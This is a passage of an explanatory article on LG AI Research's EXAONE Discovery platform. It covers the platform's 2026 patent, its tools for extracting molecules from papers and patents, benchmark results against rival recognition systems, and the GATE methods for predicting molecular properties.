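# EXAONE Discovery: LG's patented AI platform for finding materials and drugs

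## What is EXAONE Discovery, and what did LG announce in February 2026?

EXAONE Discovery is a software platform for finding new materials and drugs. LG AI Research, the artificial intelligence laboratory of South Korea's LG Group, built it on EXAONE, its family of AI models. The platform extracts information from scientific papers and patents, including molecules shown only as drawings. It then estimates how molecules will behave and proposes candidates for chemists to make and test.

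In early February 2026, LG AI Research announced that it had registered a Korean patent on the platform, which DigitalToday, a Korean news site, identified as No. 2869378. Asia Business Daily's *Reviewing 40 Million Substances in a Single Day* and Financial News' *LG AI Research Registers AI Patent* (2026) date the announcement to Tuesday, 3 February, while DigitalToday says "Monday", which would be the 2nd. The 3rd is better supported, since Financial News published its story that afternoon. LG AI Research's later *LG Showcases EXAONE's Real-World Industry Impact and Latest AI Research* (2026) says only "earlier this year". LG did not give a date for the registration itself, saying only that it had completed it "recently".

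LG described Discovery as a platform that analyses papers, patents, molecular structures and images together and picks out promising substances "dozens of times" faster than before. A researcher can select a molecule directly in a document or refer to it in conversation by a short label, such as "m3" or "m5", instead of typing in its chemical structure. LG named cosmetic ingredients, battery materials and drugs as the uses. In its main example, from cosmetics, LG said a review of more than 40 million substances had taken one day instead of 22 months. It also said the patent protects the whole process, from extracting molecules to predicting new substances. All three news reports are based on what LG told them, and none quotes an outside chemist or patent lawyer.

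### The research cycle that the software is meant to shorten

Chemists usually look for a new material by repeating a cycle of design, synthesis and testing. They design a structure that might have the right properties, then synthesise it by building the molecule from simpler ones through a series of chemical reactions. They measure the product's properties and use the results, which are often disappointing, to guide the next design. Asia Business Daily described this process for cosmetic ingredients, and it is much the same for battery and display materials.

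The loop is slow because there are so many structures to choose from. LG (2022) described the possible electrolyte compounds for one type of battery as "virtually infinite" and said trillions of molecules might serve as light-emitting materials for screens. A laboratory can make only a tiny fraction of these, so its success depends heavily on which ones it tries.

Software can help at several points, starting before the design stage, when a chemist needs to know what others have already made. Much of that knowledge is in drawings that a text search cannot find. 박 (2026), in *LG AI, 논문 그림 속 분자까지 읽는다…엘스비어 연구 플랫폼에 적용*, gives the example of a drug researcher whose "new" candidate resembles a substance in a ten-year-old paper. If the paper shows the molecule only as a picture, the researcher's search may miss it.

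At the design stage, one model can rank a long list of structures before a laboratory makes any of them, and a second can estimate whether each one is practical to synthesise. After each round of tests, software can also help choose the next experiment. According to 김 (2026), in *LG, 제조·금융·과학에 '엑사원' 투입…전문가 AI 사업화 속도*, LG intends to do this by running precise experiments around molecules that already look good and searching more widely where there is little data.

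The platform saves time mostly by reducing the number of experimental cycles, since each reaction still takes as long as before. When LG launched it in 2023, the company forecast in *초거대 멀티모달 AI ‘엑사원(EXAONE) 2.0’ 공개* (2023) that trial syntheses would fall from more than 10,000 to a few dozen, and that research and development time would fall from 40 months to five. That would cut syntheses more than a hundredfold but time only eightfold. LG did not break the figures down, but one would expect such a gap if the remaining work still ran at laboratory speed. LG made both forecasts before it had opened the platform to the group's own chemists.

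### Four terms, with ethanol as the example

Four technical terms come up throughout this subject, and ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is a small enough molecule to illustrate them all. It has two carbon atoms in a row, an oxygen atom at the end, and six hydrogen atoms around them.

SMILES is a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. Each letter is an atom, adjacent letters are atoms joined by a single bond, and the reader fills in the hydrogens from the ordinary rules of chemistry. Larger molecules need extra symbols for rings, branches and double bonds, but the result is still a string that a computer can store, compare and search.

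A chemist writing a paper would more likely draw ethanol as a short bent line with "OH" at one end. The bend and the bare end each stand for an unlabeled carbon atom. Optical chemical structure recognition, or OCSR, turns such a picture into CCO or an equivalent record of atoms and bonds. A small error can produce a different compound. If the software misses one segment of the line, it gets CO, which is methanol, a far more poisonous alcohol. If it puts the oxygen in the middle, it gets COC, which is dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature with the same atoms as ethanol.

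Property prediction means estimating a molecule's measurable behaviour from its structure. Given CCO, which represents ethanol, a model might return a boiling point, a solubility in water and a likely toxicity. This is useful for molecules that nobody has made yet, since anyone can look up that ethanol boils at 78 °C. Ko (2025), in *[AAAI-25] Study on Denoising Distillation Model Using 3D Coordinates*, a post from LG AI Research, describes the advantage as fast and fairly accurate answers where prediction or simulation by traditional methods is difficult.

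Virtual screening applies such predictions to a whole list of molecules before any lab work. Suppose a manufacturer wants a liquid that mixes with water and boils above 70 °C. Methanol fails because it boils at about 65 °C, and so does dimethyl ether, which boils far below freezing. Ethanol passes, as does the slightly longer 1-propanol (CCCO), which boils at 97 °C. In a real screen, the values would be estimates, so the filter would reject some good molecules and let through some bad ones. A laboratory still has to make and test the molecules that pass.

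### From a literature reader to the AI Co-Scientist

LG Group set up LG AI Research in December 2020, and a year later the laboratory showed its first EXAONE model, short for "Expert AI for everyone". The model had 300 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. From the start, one of its intended uses was to find new materials by analyzing about 20 million chemistry documents covering a hundred years (LG, 2021).

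Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Chief* (2025) reported that about 60,000 people, three quarters of the group's staff, used an office assistant built on EXAONE. The largest EXAONE model so far is K-EXAONE 2.0, with 750 billion parameters. *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개* (권 and 서, 2026) reported that LG AI Research published it on 31 July 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use. Alongside these general models, LG has developed several specialist products, including Discovery and others for factories and finance.

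The name EXAONE Discovery was in use by 8 December 2022, when LG AI Research held its yearly public event. LG's English release used it for a platform that turned the text, formulas, tables and images of papers and patents into a database. The Korean release of the same day, LG's *초거대 AI ‘엑사원’, 산업 현장 난제 해결사로 나섰다* (2022), described the same technology without the name. At that point, LG showed essentially a tool for reading scientific literature. It presented its work on battery electrolytes and light-emitting materials as separate projects with their own models.

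The reader's central component was an OCSR method that LG AI Research presented that year at the AI conference NeurIPS. The method identifies each atom and each type of bond, whereas earlier systems produced one text string for the whole molecule. LG claimed a more than hundredfold improvement over existing models. In English, it applied the figure to "recognition rate and efficiency", but in Korean only to efficiency. The Korean wording is more believable, because a gain that large in recognition rate would mean that earlier systems had recognized less than 1% of molecules.

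Discovery became a design tool as well on 19 July 2023, when LG launched it alongside EXAONE 2.0, a model that had learned from about 45 million specialist documents and 350 million images. LG named three technologies inside it:

- Deep Document Understanding, which converts papers and patents into data;
- Universal Molecular Design, which proposes structures;
- Neural Chemical Synthesis, which predicts the outcome of making them.

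In the demonstration, the presenters looked for an additive for a more environmentally friendly battery. They questioned the AI to review the literature, extract molecules, design candidates and then predict their synthesis. LG had therefore already shown the public much of the sequence that it described two and a half years later, when it announced the patent. LG's account of the demonstration does not use labels such as "m3".

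In May 2025, LG introduced MolMole, which extracts structural formulas from documents. *Release of MolMole, an AI That Understands Chemical Molecular Structural Formula Information* (Jo, Chun and Kim, 2025) presents it as part of the same research on document understanding. Two months later, according to Asia Business Daily, LG unveiled EXAONE 4.0 VL, a general model that handles images and molecular structures as well as text.

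By 2026, LG was presenting the platform together with its "AI Co-Scientist", a research assistant that chemists question in ordinary language. (Google uses the same name for a different system.) LG has described the relationship between the two inconsistently. In February, it called Discovery the core technology behind the AI Co-Scientist, but in July, LG AI Research wrote that the core technologies behind the AI Co-Scientist power Discovery. The two names probably refer to largely the same software, with "AI Co-Scientist" emphasizing the conversational side and "Discovery" the underlying platform.

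LG demonstrated Discovery live in July 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in Seoul. In September it described the next step, a laboratory where AI and robots would work together around the clock, due to start running at the end of 2026. As 김 describes the plan, the AI chooses what to make, robots synthesise and evaluate it, and the AI learns from the results before choosing again. The software is also meant to check for chemical hazards beforehand and to design only experiments within the equipment's temperature and pressure limits. If this works, it would extend LG's system from prediction to synthesis and testing. Park Je-seop, who leads a research and development team at LG Chem, the group's chemicals company, said that such a laboratory also needs reproducible data, safety standards for dangerous substances and a record of exceptions. Researchers would still make the final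 decisions.

### Who can use it

LG built Discovery first for its own researchers, and at the 2023 launch it promised access to chemists and biologists within the group from the fourth quarter of that year. Among its affiliates, LG has most publicised the platform's use by LG Household & Health Care, which makes cosmetics and was preparing products with ingredients from the platform when LG announced the patent.

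LG has partnered with companies outside the group. GS Caltex, an oil refiner, worked with LG AI Research on a trial project to find a fluid that cools data centre servers submerged in it, and Discovery recommended the candidates. D&D Pharmatech, a drug developer, signed an agreement in June 2026 to develop peptide drugs, which consist of short chains of amino acids. According to *LG ExaOne Advances New Drug Development Model* (Kim, 2026), LG's AI designs the molecules, and D&D Pharmatech makes and tests them and takes them through clinical trials. Kim calls the software "EXAONE Agent AI" and does not mention Discovery, so it is hard to tell how much of the platform D&D Pharmatech itself uses.

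The scientific publisher Elsevier uses only the part of LG's technology that reads molecules. It uses this to expand the data in Reaxys, its search service for chemists, as 박 reported in September 2026. Chemists who subscribe to Reaxys may therefore benefit from LG's work without access to Discovery.

It is less clear whether an outside company can simply buy the platform. At the September event, Lee Hwa-young, who heads AI business development at LG AI Research, said that the laboratory would supply its industrial AI to anyone, including LG's rival Samsung. Korean customers would mainly install it on their own servers, and foreign customers would use it through a cloud service. But 황 (2026), in *LG AI연구원 "삼성도 원하면 '엑사원 태뷸러' 제공⋯누구와도 협력*, reports that this offer centres on EXAONE Tabular, a model that makes predictions from tables of factory data. GS Caltex and D&D Pharmatech gained access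 to Discovery through joint projects with LG.

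## How does the software read molecules in papers and patents?

LG has documented MolMole, the molecule reader that Elsevier uses, better than any other part of the technology. MolMole, introduced in May 2025, uses three AI models to extract the molecules and reactions drawn in a PDF. *MolMole* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes each model and compares it with rival tools.

In 2022 LG called OCSR one of EXAONE Discovery's core technologies, and Financial News reported that the patent also covers molecule extraction, so Discovery almost certainly contains a reader of this kind. The reader is probably MolMole, since LG would have little reason to maintain two, but this is an inference because Jo and colleagues never mention Discovery when announcing MolMole. Discovery may well run newer models than those in the 2025 paper.

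### From a PDF page to a list of molecules

MolMole first turns each page of the PDF into an image. Two of its models, ViDetect and ViReact, then work on that image in parallel.

ViDetect finds the molecules and draws a bounding box around each one. LG based it on DINO, a design for detecting objects in pictures, and trained it on private data. A clean-up step deletes overlapping boxes based on their size and the model's confidence in them. LG chose this design partly for speed. DECIMER, a rival, traces the area of each molecule, which takes a lot of computing. Another rival, OpenChemIE, produces its boxes one at a time, so it slows down on crowded pages.

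ViReact reads reaction diagrams, in which an arrow leads from the starting substances to the products, usually with the conditions written beside it. It follows the design of an earlier system, RxnScribe. One half of the model condenses the image into numbers, and the other writes out the reactions piece by piece, giving each component's role and position. RxnScribe learned from diagrams already cut out of the page, so it normally needs another program, a layout parser, to extract them from a full document. LG trained ViReact on whole pages to avoid that step, because a bad cut can lose part of a reaction.

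ViMore, the OCSR model, converts each molecule that ViDetect has boxed into a SMILES string or a MOLfile, which is a text file listing the atoms, their positions and the bonds between them. Discovery can then give the molecule a label such as "m3" and pass it on for property prediction.

Drawings often leave out quantities, temperatures and the order of steps, which chemists put in the text. LG has also worked on reading this text, again with Elsevier. Kim and Jang (2022), in *[CLEF 2022] Context Aware Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction*, describe LG's entry in a competition on chemical patents. LG entered two of the five tasks and came first among four teams. One task was to mark ten kinds of item in a passage, such as starting materials and reaction products, and the other was to link those items to the words that describe each reaction step. LG had trained its language model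 further on chemistry journals and biomedical papers, and gave the model as much of each passage as would fit because the relevant words were sometimes several lines apart. Discovery also reads text, possibly with this model.

### One drawing, step by step

Acetone, the solvent in many nail polish removers, is a convenient example. A chemist draws it as two lines that meet in a peak, with two short parallel lines rising from the peak to a letter O. ViMore looks for the places where atoms sit, identifies the element at each and predicts the type of each bond. Here it should find four atoms and three bonds:

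| Part | What is on the page | What the software should record |
|---|---|---|
| Atom 1 | Left end of the line, no letter | Carbon |
| Atom 2 | Peak, no letter | Carbon |
| Atom 3 | Right end of the line, no letter | Carbon |
| Atom 4 | Letter O | Oxygen |
| Bond 1–2 | One line | Single |
| Bond 2–3 | One line | Single |
| Bond 2–4 | Two parallel lines | Double |

Such a record is a molecular graph, a set of points with connections between them. To write it as SMILES, the software lists the carbons in order and puts the side branch in parentheses, which gives CC(=O)C, where the equals sign represents the double bond.

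Suppose the scan is poor and the two parallel lines have run together. The software reads bond 2–4 as single and writes CC(O)C. With its hydrogens filled in, that is isopropyl alcohol, or rubbing alcohol. The string is valid, so you can't spot the mistake from it alone. The error would matter in the earlier screen for a liquid that mixes with water and boils above 70 °C. Acetone boils at 56 °C and should fail, but it would pass because it was recorded as isopropyl alcohol, which boils at 82 °C.

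Systems that write a SMILES string directly from the picture, much as a captioning program describes a photograph, can produce a plausible molecule that is not on the page. Chun and colleagues say that ViMore avoids these "hallucination" errors because it has to locate each atom and bond. This seems to be an advantage, but it doesn't prevent the acetone mistake, where the software finds the right bond but gets its type wrong. The paper also overstates how much ViMore differs from MolScribe, the OCSR model inside OpenChemIE. It groups MolScribe with the systems that go straight to SMILES, but *MolRecBench-Wild* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MolScribe as predicting the full molecular graph.

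### How well it did in LG's tests

Researchers already had collections of cropped molecule images for testing OCSR, but LG wanted to test the whole process, starting from a full page. It assembled 300 pages from patents, with 2,482 molecules and 728 reactions, and 250 pages from scientific articles, with 1,415 molecules and 294 reactions. For each page, LG recorded the correct boxes, reaction components and MOLfiles.

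LG scored detection by how well the predicted boxes overlapped the correct ones, measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It averaged its results over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Precision is the share of the software's boxes that are right, recall is the share of the true molecules it finds, and F1 combines the two.

To test conversion, LG gave each system perfectly cropped images of molecules and counted how often its SMILES exactly matched the correct one. It also calculated Tanimoto similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for a molecule that shares many structural features with the right one. In the combined test, which was the strictest, a molecule counted only if its box overlapped the true box by at least half, on the same measure, and its SMILES was correct.

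In this table, the figure before each slash is for patents and the figure after it is for articles. All figures are percentages except the Tanimoto scores.

| Measure | DECIMER 2.0 | OpenChemIE | MolMole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, average precision | 89.1 / 83.9 | 79.6 / 76.4 | 91.4 / 92.8 |
| Detection, average recall | 93.0 / 89.6 | 84.1 / 82.0 | 93.8 / 94.9 |
| Detection, F1 | 91.0 / 86.7 | 81.8 / 79.1 | 92.6 / 93.8 |
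| Conversion, exact SMILES | 75.3 / 68.1 | 70.9 / 72.9 | 90.0 / 88.0 |
| Conversion, Tanimoto | 0.914 / 0.892 | 0.913 / 0.951 | 0.957 / 0.931 |
| Combined, precision | 73.8 / 67.3 | 69.3 / 70.1 | 89.5 / 86.7 |
| Combined, recall | 73.7 / 67.3 | 68.2 / 71.0 | 88.7 / 86.8 |
| Combined, F1 | 73.8 / 67.3 | 68.8 / 70.6 | 89.1 / 86.8 |

MolMole leads on everything except Tanimoto similarity for articles, where MolScribe is ahead. Since an exact match scores 1, the average similarity of the wrong readings can be estimated. On articles, it was about 0.43 for ViMore and 0.82 for MolScribe. ViMore made fewer than half as many mistakes, but they were larger, perhaps because some readings failed altogether. That may be an acceptable trade-off, as a chemist is more likely to notice a very wrong molecule than one with a single bond out of place.

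Even so, the combined recall means that MolMole missed or misread about 470 of the 3,897 molecules, or one in eight, which is a lot for a chemist checking whether a compound is new.

For reactions, LG used two ways of scoring. The soft score looks only at molecules, ignoring text, and does not distinguish the starting materials from other substances near the arrow. The hard score requires every component to be right, including the conditions. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

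| System | Patents, soft | Patents, hard | Articles, soft | Articles, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReactionDataExtractor 2.0, whole page | 33.2 | 12.7 | 39.2 | 11.9 |
| ReactionDataExtractor 2.0, with layout parser | 41.1 | 18.8 | 55.7 | 23.4 |
| RxnScribe, whole page | 82.2 | 49.0 | 82.9 | 51.0 |
| RxnScribe, with layout parser | 74.9 | 50.3 | 78.1 | 53.2 |
| ViReact | 98.0 | 92.5 | 97.0 | 84.6 |

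LG's summary gives only the soft figures of 98.0% and 97.0%. The hard score for articles, 84.6%, is a better guide for someone who wants to repeat a reaction. RxnScribe had better soft scores without the layout parser, but slightly better hard scores with it. Chun and colleagues say only that RxnScribe did better without the parser, and suggest that the parser introduces errors.

LG then tested ViMore on four public collections of cropped images. In these results, the number before the slash is the share of exact matches by InChI, a standard chemical identifier, and the number after it is the share by SMILES.

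| Collection | Images | DECIMER | MolScribe | MolGrapher | ViMore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEF | 992 | 72.0 / 71.5 | 79.6 / 83.0 | 49.6 / 49.3 | 85.3 / 87.5 |
| JPO | 450 | 66.4 / 66.7 | 75.3 / 75.6 | 55.6 / 56.0 | 81.5 / 81.5 |
| UOB | 5,740 | 98.7 / 90.1 | 98.3 / 89.6 | 95.0 / 86.9 | 96.4 / 87.9 |
| USPTO | 5,719 | 63.0 / 60.8 | 93.4 / 93.5 | 63.9 / 63.5 | 93.8 / 93.8 |

ViMore came first on three of the four benchmarks and third on UOB. It led on USPTO by only about 23 of 5,719 images when scored by InChI. Its result on JPO is more impressive, because those images come from Japanese patents and are mostly low-resolution.

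I would not lean too heavily on the rivals' scores, since LG installed and ran their software itself.

 

Yang and colleagues report scores above 90% for MolGrapher on collections such as USPTO and UOB, whereas LG measured about 64% on USPTO. The collections also exist in different versions. Yang and colleagues count 5,638 images in USPTO and 906 in CLEF, both fewer than LG used. *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph* (2026) points out that a meaningful comparison requires testing every system on the same examples with one fixed scoring procedure. LG did this within its own tests, but its scores are hard to compare with those from other studies.

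Outsiders can repeat part of the work. LG promised to release its test pages, and Yang and colleagues list the 300 patent pages among the public benchmarks, but not the 250 article pages.

### Scans, abbreviations and Markush structures

Many patents exist only as scans, in which specks can look like atoms, thin lines fade, and neighbouring lines merge. Jo and colleagues add that patents often pack molecules tightly together or put them inside tables. Articles are usually sharper, but they often show parts of a molecule or its background in colour, which also makes recognition harder.

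Abbreviations are difficult because misreading one letter can change the molecule. Chemists write "Ph" for phenyl, a ring of six carbon atoms. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, DECIMER read "Ph" as "Pb", the symbol for lead. A person would probably notice that lead made no sense there, but software that reads only the shapes of letters can't check for that.

Patents use Markush structures, drawings that each stand for many molecules, to claim a whole family of compounds. The drawing shows a fixed core with placeholders such as R1 and R2, and the text defines what each can be. If R1 can be any of three groups and R2 any of four, the drawing covers twelve molecules, and real patents can cover far more. No single ordinary SMILES string can represent them all, and the software cannot list them without reading the text.

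Most systems treat placeholders such as R1 as abbreviations and ignore their definitions, according to *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph*. *MarkushGrapher-2* (Strohmeyer, 2026) presents a system that processes the image and text together, and a hand-checked test set of Markush structures from five patent offices. ViMore can record the wavy bonds common in patents and the brackets that mark repeating units in polymers, but Chun and colleagues describe no step that looks up what R1 means. This is a significant gap for a tool that reads patents, unless another part of Discovery fills it.

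Some molecules do not fit the output format. SMILES is poorly suited to metals bonded to several groups at once, and MOLfiles cannot record every unusual bond that chemists draw. Even if the software read such a molecule perfectly, it would lose information when saving the result.

### Harder drawings and newer systems

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark because they thought the existing ones were too easy. They took 5,029 drawings from 820 recent chemistry papers, and 47 annotators with chemistry backgrounds helped prepare the correct answers. They defined 18 visual difficulties, such as blur and stray arrows, and 19 chemical ones. By their count, LG's patent pages contain fewer than ten of the visual difficulties and fewer than three of the chemical ones.

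The 18 systems tested had low scores. MolScribe did best, with 41.1% of its SMILES correct, followed by MolNexTR at 40.9% and GTR-Mol-VLM at 40.4%. DECIMER got 22.8%. Among general AI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30.1% and GPT-5 got 19.7%, but both date from 2025 and newer models may do much better.

ViMore was not among the 18. MolScribe's score fell from 72.9% on LG's article pages to 41.1% here, so ViMore's would probably fall too, but we can't tell by how much. The benchmark is also somewhat harder than everyday reading, because Yang and colleagues selected drawings to cover the full range of difficulty, and ordinary papers would contain fewer of the worst cases.

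LG compared ViMore with systems published by 2023 and left out MolNexTR and MolParser, which both appeared in 2024. *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph* reports that MolParser and the newer MolSight improved accuracy further by using larger collections of images and text and models that process both. In *MolSight*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues train their system on SMILES and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *MolParser-Mobile* (2026) focuses on reading very large collections of papers quickly. In May 2025, MolMole outperformed the systems LG chose on most measures, but that is weak evidence that it leads at the end of 2026.

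Elsevier's decision to use LG's technology is the best outside support for it. In *Elsevier and LG AI Research unlock more chemistry hidden in scientific images*, their joint announcement of September 2026, the companies say that Elsevier validates each extraction process against its Reaxys benchmarks before using it. 김 reported in November that Elsevier also checked that quality held up when it processed documents in bulk. Elsevier sells chemical data, so it has good reason to be strict. But the announcement gives no accuracy figures, and its claim that LG's technology beats the alternatives rests on LG's own MolMole results.

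The announcement describes molecule detection, reaction parsing and OCSR as parts of "a single model", while MolMole has three models. The announcement may refer to a newer version, or it may just be loosely worded. Elsevier has started with individual substances and left reactions for the next stage, although ViReact had the highest scores in LG's paper. Perhaps the hard scores, or the work of fitting reactions into Reaxys, were part of the reason.

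### Checking a reading with a second model

ViMore rates each of its outputs as low, medium or high confidence, which helps users judge which readings to distrust when errors are this common. *Device and Method for Measuring Reliability of Molecular Structure Prediction Model* (Kim, Jo and Lee, 2026), a European patent application from LG, describes a way of measuring confidence. LG filed it in January 2025, and the European Patent Office published it in May 2026 as an application, not a granted patent. All three inventors also worked on MolMole, so ViMore's ratings may come from this method, although the application does not establish that.

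The method involves what the application calls "image rendering". As the claims describe it, the software marks the predicted atoms and bonds on the original drawing instead of redrawing the molecule, with different markings for different kinds. A second AI model then receives the marked drawing and the molecular graph, extracts features from both, and combines them to produce a confidence score. LG trains this model on matching and mismatched pairs of drawings and graphs.

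In the acetone example, the software would put its marking for a single bond over two parallel lines. The second model should have learned to give this mismatch a low score. The system can then store only the readings that score above a chosen level.

If LG sets that level higher, fewer wrong molecules enter the database, but more correct ones are left out. The check also cannot recover a molecule that ViDetect missed, because there is no reading to score.

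Software that checks its own work warrants some caution. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026) cites *VERDICT*, whose title says that agreement, not self-verification, certifies a reading of a real journal drawing. "Agreement" presumably means that separate systems arrived at the same molecule. LG's method falls between agreement and self-verification, because its second model is separate but only judges the first model's answer and never reads the drawing independently.

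### Where the "100×" figure comes from

In February 2026, Asia Business Outlook's *LG AI Research Patents EXAONE Discovery AI for Science* reported LG's claim that the platform reads chemical structures "over 100× better than current models". The figure comes from LG's December 2022 announcement, so "current models" means the models of 2022. The article's other examples, including battery solvents, cancer vaccines and camera lenses at LG Innotek, also match that announcement.

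By "efficiency", LG's Korean text almost certainly meant needing fewer training examples. LG did not name the paper behind the claim, but it was almost certainly *CEDe* (Hormazabal, Park and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at the same conference, covers the same subject and shares several authors with MolMole. *CEDe* compared systems that detect atoms and bonds with systems that caption the whole image. The detection systems performed as well or better "even with 100x fewer training examples".

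So the figure describes how many pictures the software needed to learn from, not its accuracy or reading speed. The finding is plausible, and *Atom-Level Optical Chemical Structure Recognition with Limited Supervision* (2024) also says that methods of this type typically need fewer images. But it adds that they depend on detailed annotation of each image, which is often unavailable, for example for hand-drawn molecules. Because of this extra annotation, needing a hundred times fewer pictures does not reduce the work by the same factor.

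In December 2022, Asia Business Daily's *Bio, Battery, and Display Site 'Hong Gil-dong'* already omitted the qualification, writing that the technology "outperforms existing models by more than 100 times" without saying at what. Kim's *From General AI to Expert AI* kept the word "efficiency" but did not explain it.

The difference in accuracy was much smaller in LG's own tests. ViMore misread 10.0% of cropped images of molecules from patents, while DECIMER, the closest rival, misread 24.7%, about two and a half times as many.

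## How does it predict what a molecule will do and propose new ones?

Once the software has turned a drawing into a SMILES string, it can estimate the molecule's properties and search for better molecules. LG AI Research has published test results for two prediction methods, the Geometrically Aligned Transfer Encoder (GATE) and denoising distillation, but has linked only the second to Discovery by name. Ko, who worked on both, wrote in 2025 that denoising distillation was the foundation for a cosmetic ingredient that LG found with the platform. GATE is probably in Discovery too, since it comes from the same team and matches two of the LG patent applications listed in IPQwery's *LG Management Development Institute Co., Ltd*.

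There is less evidence for the other steps, which are generating molecules, predicting reactions and checking whether a molecule can be made. The evidence consists of a web page and patent abstracts without test results.

### From a string to a graph to a vector

The software first converts the SMILES string into a molecular graph, like the one for acetone. Because a neural network works on numbers, the software then describes each atom with a short list of numbers for its element and similar features, and each bond with numbers for its type. GATE then uses a directed message-passing network (D-MPNN), which researchers outside LG developed.

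This network treats every bond as two arrows, one in each direction. Ethanol (CCO) has two bonds, so it has four arrows. At first, the arrow from the middle carbon to the oxygen holds information about only that carbon and that bond. In the next step, the network adds the information from the arrow that runs from the end carbon to the middle one, so the arrow into the oxygen now describes the whole carbon chain. The network leaves out the arrow from the oxygen to the middle carbon, which would only return the oxygen's own information.

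After a few steps, the network combines the arrows that point to each atom, then adds up the results for all the atoms. This gives a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the molecule. Dimethyl ether (COC) has the same atoms as ethanol, but its oxygen has arrows from two carbons instead of one, so it gets a different vector.

The last part of the network, called the head, turns the vector into an estimate of a property such as boiling point. Its first estimates are useless because the network starts with random settings. During training, the software compares each estimate with a measured value and adjusts the settings to reduce the average squared error. The developers then test the network on molecules they kept out of training.

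LG was using deep learning to predict molecular properties before LG AI Research existed. *Deep-learning Prediction Based Molecular Structure Virtual Screening* (2020), from LG Chem, presents a system that predicted the properties of light-emitting materials for displays. The company's chemists measured the molecules it selected and used the results to update the model.

### GATE: borrowing from properties with more data

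Some properties are much better documented than others. For GATE, LG collected 73,507 measurements of the Kovats retention index, which reflects how long a substance takes to pass through a gas chromatograph. It had only 525 for heat of vaporisation, the energy needed to turn a liquid into vapour, and 242 for critical temperature, above which no pressure can liquefy a gas. Ko says LG's affiliates often work with molecules and properties that are missing from public data.

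Transfer learning can help here by using what a model learns about one property to predict a related one. Molecules that attract each other strongly tend to have both a high boiling point and a high heat of vaporisation, so learning from thousands of boiling points should improve a model's estimates of heat of vaporisation, for which there is less data. This is difficult because the model for each property arranges molecules in its own way, so a position in one arrangement has no meaning in another.

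Ko, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Geometrically Aligned Transfer Encoder for Inductive Transfer in Regression Tasks*, deal with this by training the models to translate their positions into a shared space. Each property has its own encoder, which gives a molecule a position made up of 50 numbers. A transfer network converts that position into the shared space, and an inverse network converts the result into a position for another property. The method, GATE, can therefore use a molecule's boiling-point position to estimate its heat of vaporisation.

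GATE's name refers to geometry because it treats these spaces as curved surfaces. Distances on a curved surface are hard to calculate, but a small enough patch is almost flat, which is why a street map can ignore the curvature of the Earth. GATE compares distances only within such patches.

Training minimises a total loss, which is a weighted sum of five errors:

total = regression + α × autoencoder + β × consistency + γ × mapping + δ × distance

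| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Regression | A gap between the estimated and measured values |
| Autoencoder | A change in a molecule's position after a trip to the shared space and back |
| Consistency | One molecule landing at different points in the shared space, depending on which property's encoder placed it |
| Mapping | A wrong estimate of the target property when GATE starts from the other property's coordinates |
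| Distance | A mismatch between properties in how far a molecule lies from slightly shifted copies of itself |

Ko and colleagues set all four weights to 1 but consider the distance term the most important. With only a few hundred measured molecules, a model could line up the two spaces at those points and distort everything in between. To prevent this without extra measurements, GATE makes ten slightly shifted copies of each molecule's vector and requires their spacing to match in both spaces. In the paper's training curves, adding the distance term greatly reduced overfitting, where a model fits its training data but does badly on new molecules.

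### How large GATE's errors were

Ko and colleagues presented GATE at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2024. They tested it on 23 pairs of properties, each with one property to predict and another to help predict it. They divided the molecules into training and test sets using both a random split, which puts similar molecules in both sets, and a scaffold split, which groups molecules by core structure so that the test molecules have cores absent from the training set.

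The table gives the average error over the 23 pairs as root mean square error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large errors. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the property, so a model that always predicted the property's average value would score about 1.

| Method | Random split | Scaffold split |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | 0.559 | 0.634 |
| Distillation that preserves global structure | 0.620 | 0.742 |
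| Ordinary multi-task learning | 0.626 | 0.740 |
| One property at a time | 0.664 | 0.831 |
| Transfer, retraining the whole network | 0.680 | 0.869 |
| Ordinary distillation | 0.767 | 0.980 |
| Transfer, retraining only the head | 0.911 | 1.027 |

GATE had the lowest error for 12 pairs on the random split and 13 on the scaffold split. No competing method was best for more than five pairs.

GATE's error for critical temperature on the random split was about 21 kelvin with the help of boiling-point data. Its error for density was about 0.12 grams per cubic centimetre, which is large for a chemist choosing between similar liquids.

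The choice of helper mattered a lot. On the random split, a model trained on heat of vaporisation alone scored 0.96, hardly better than guessing the average. GATE cut this to 0.54 with the Kovats index as the helper, but only to 0.92 with density. Heat of vaporisation is the target in 6 of the 23 pairs, so it strongly affects the averages.

### From two properties to forty

A useful material usually has to meet several requirements at once. A cooling fluid like the one GS Caltex wanted, for example, must flow easily and stay liquid at working temperature. *Multitask Extension of Geometrically Aligned Transfer Encoder* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2024) connected ten properties through one shared space and measured the correlation between predicted and true values. The encoder, called GATE, did best on six properties, while ordinary multi-task learning and single-property training each did best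 on two.

Averaged across the ten results, GATE improved on single-property training by 2.5%, only slightly more than the 2.2% from ordinary multi-task learning. Without viscosity, multi-task learning comes out slightly ahead. The stronger argument for GATE is that it did worse than single-property training on only two properties, melting point and dielectric constant, compared with four for multi-task learning.

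Adding properties quickly increases the computation GATE needs, because it has to compare every pair. Developers also have to set a ratio for how much each property influences each of the others. With 40 properties there are 1,560 ratios, far too many for a chemist to set by hand.

In *Scalable Multi-Task Transfer Learning for Molecular Property Prediction*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) had the software learn the ratios. It trains the model with the ratios fixed, then adjusts the ratios to reduce the error on a separate set of molecules, and repeats. Compared with GATE using constant ratios, this lowered the error for 31 of 40 properties and by 4.4% on average, but the error for viscosity rose from 0.650 to 0.739. In *Task Addition in Multi-Task Learning by Geometrical Alignment*, Yim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) worked on adding a new property to GATE with less computation.

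### Denoising distillation: learning from shapes without needing them later

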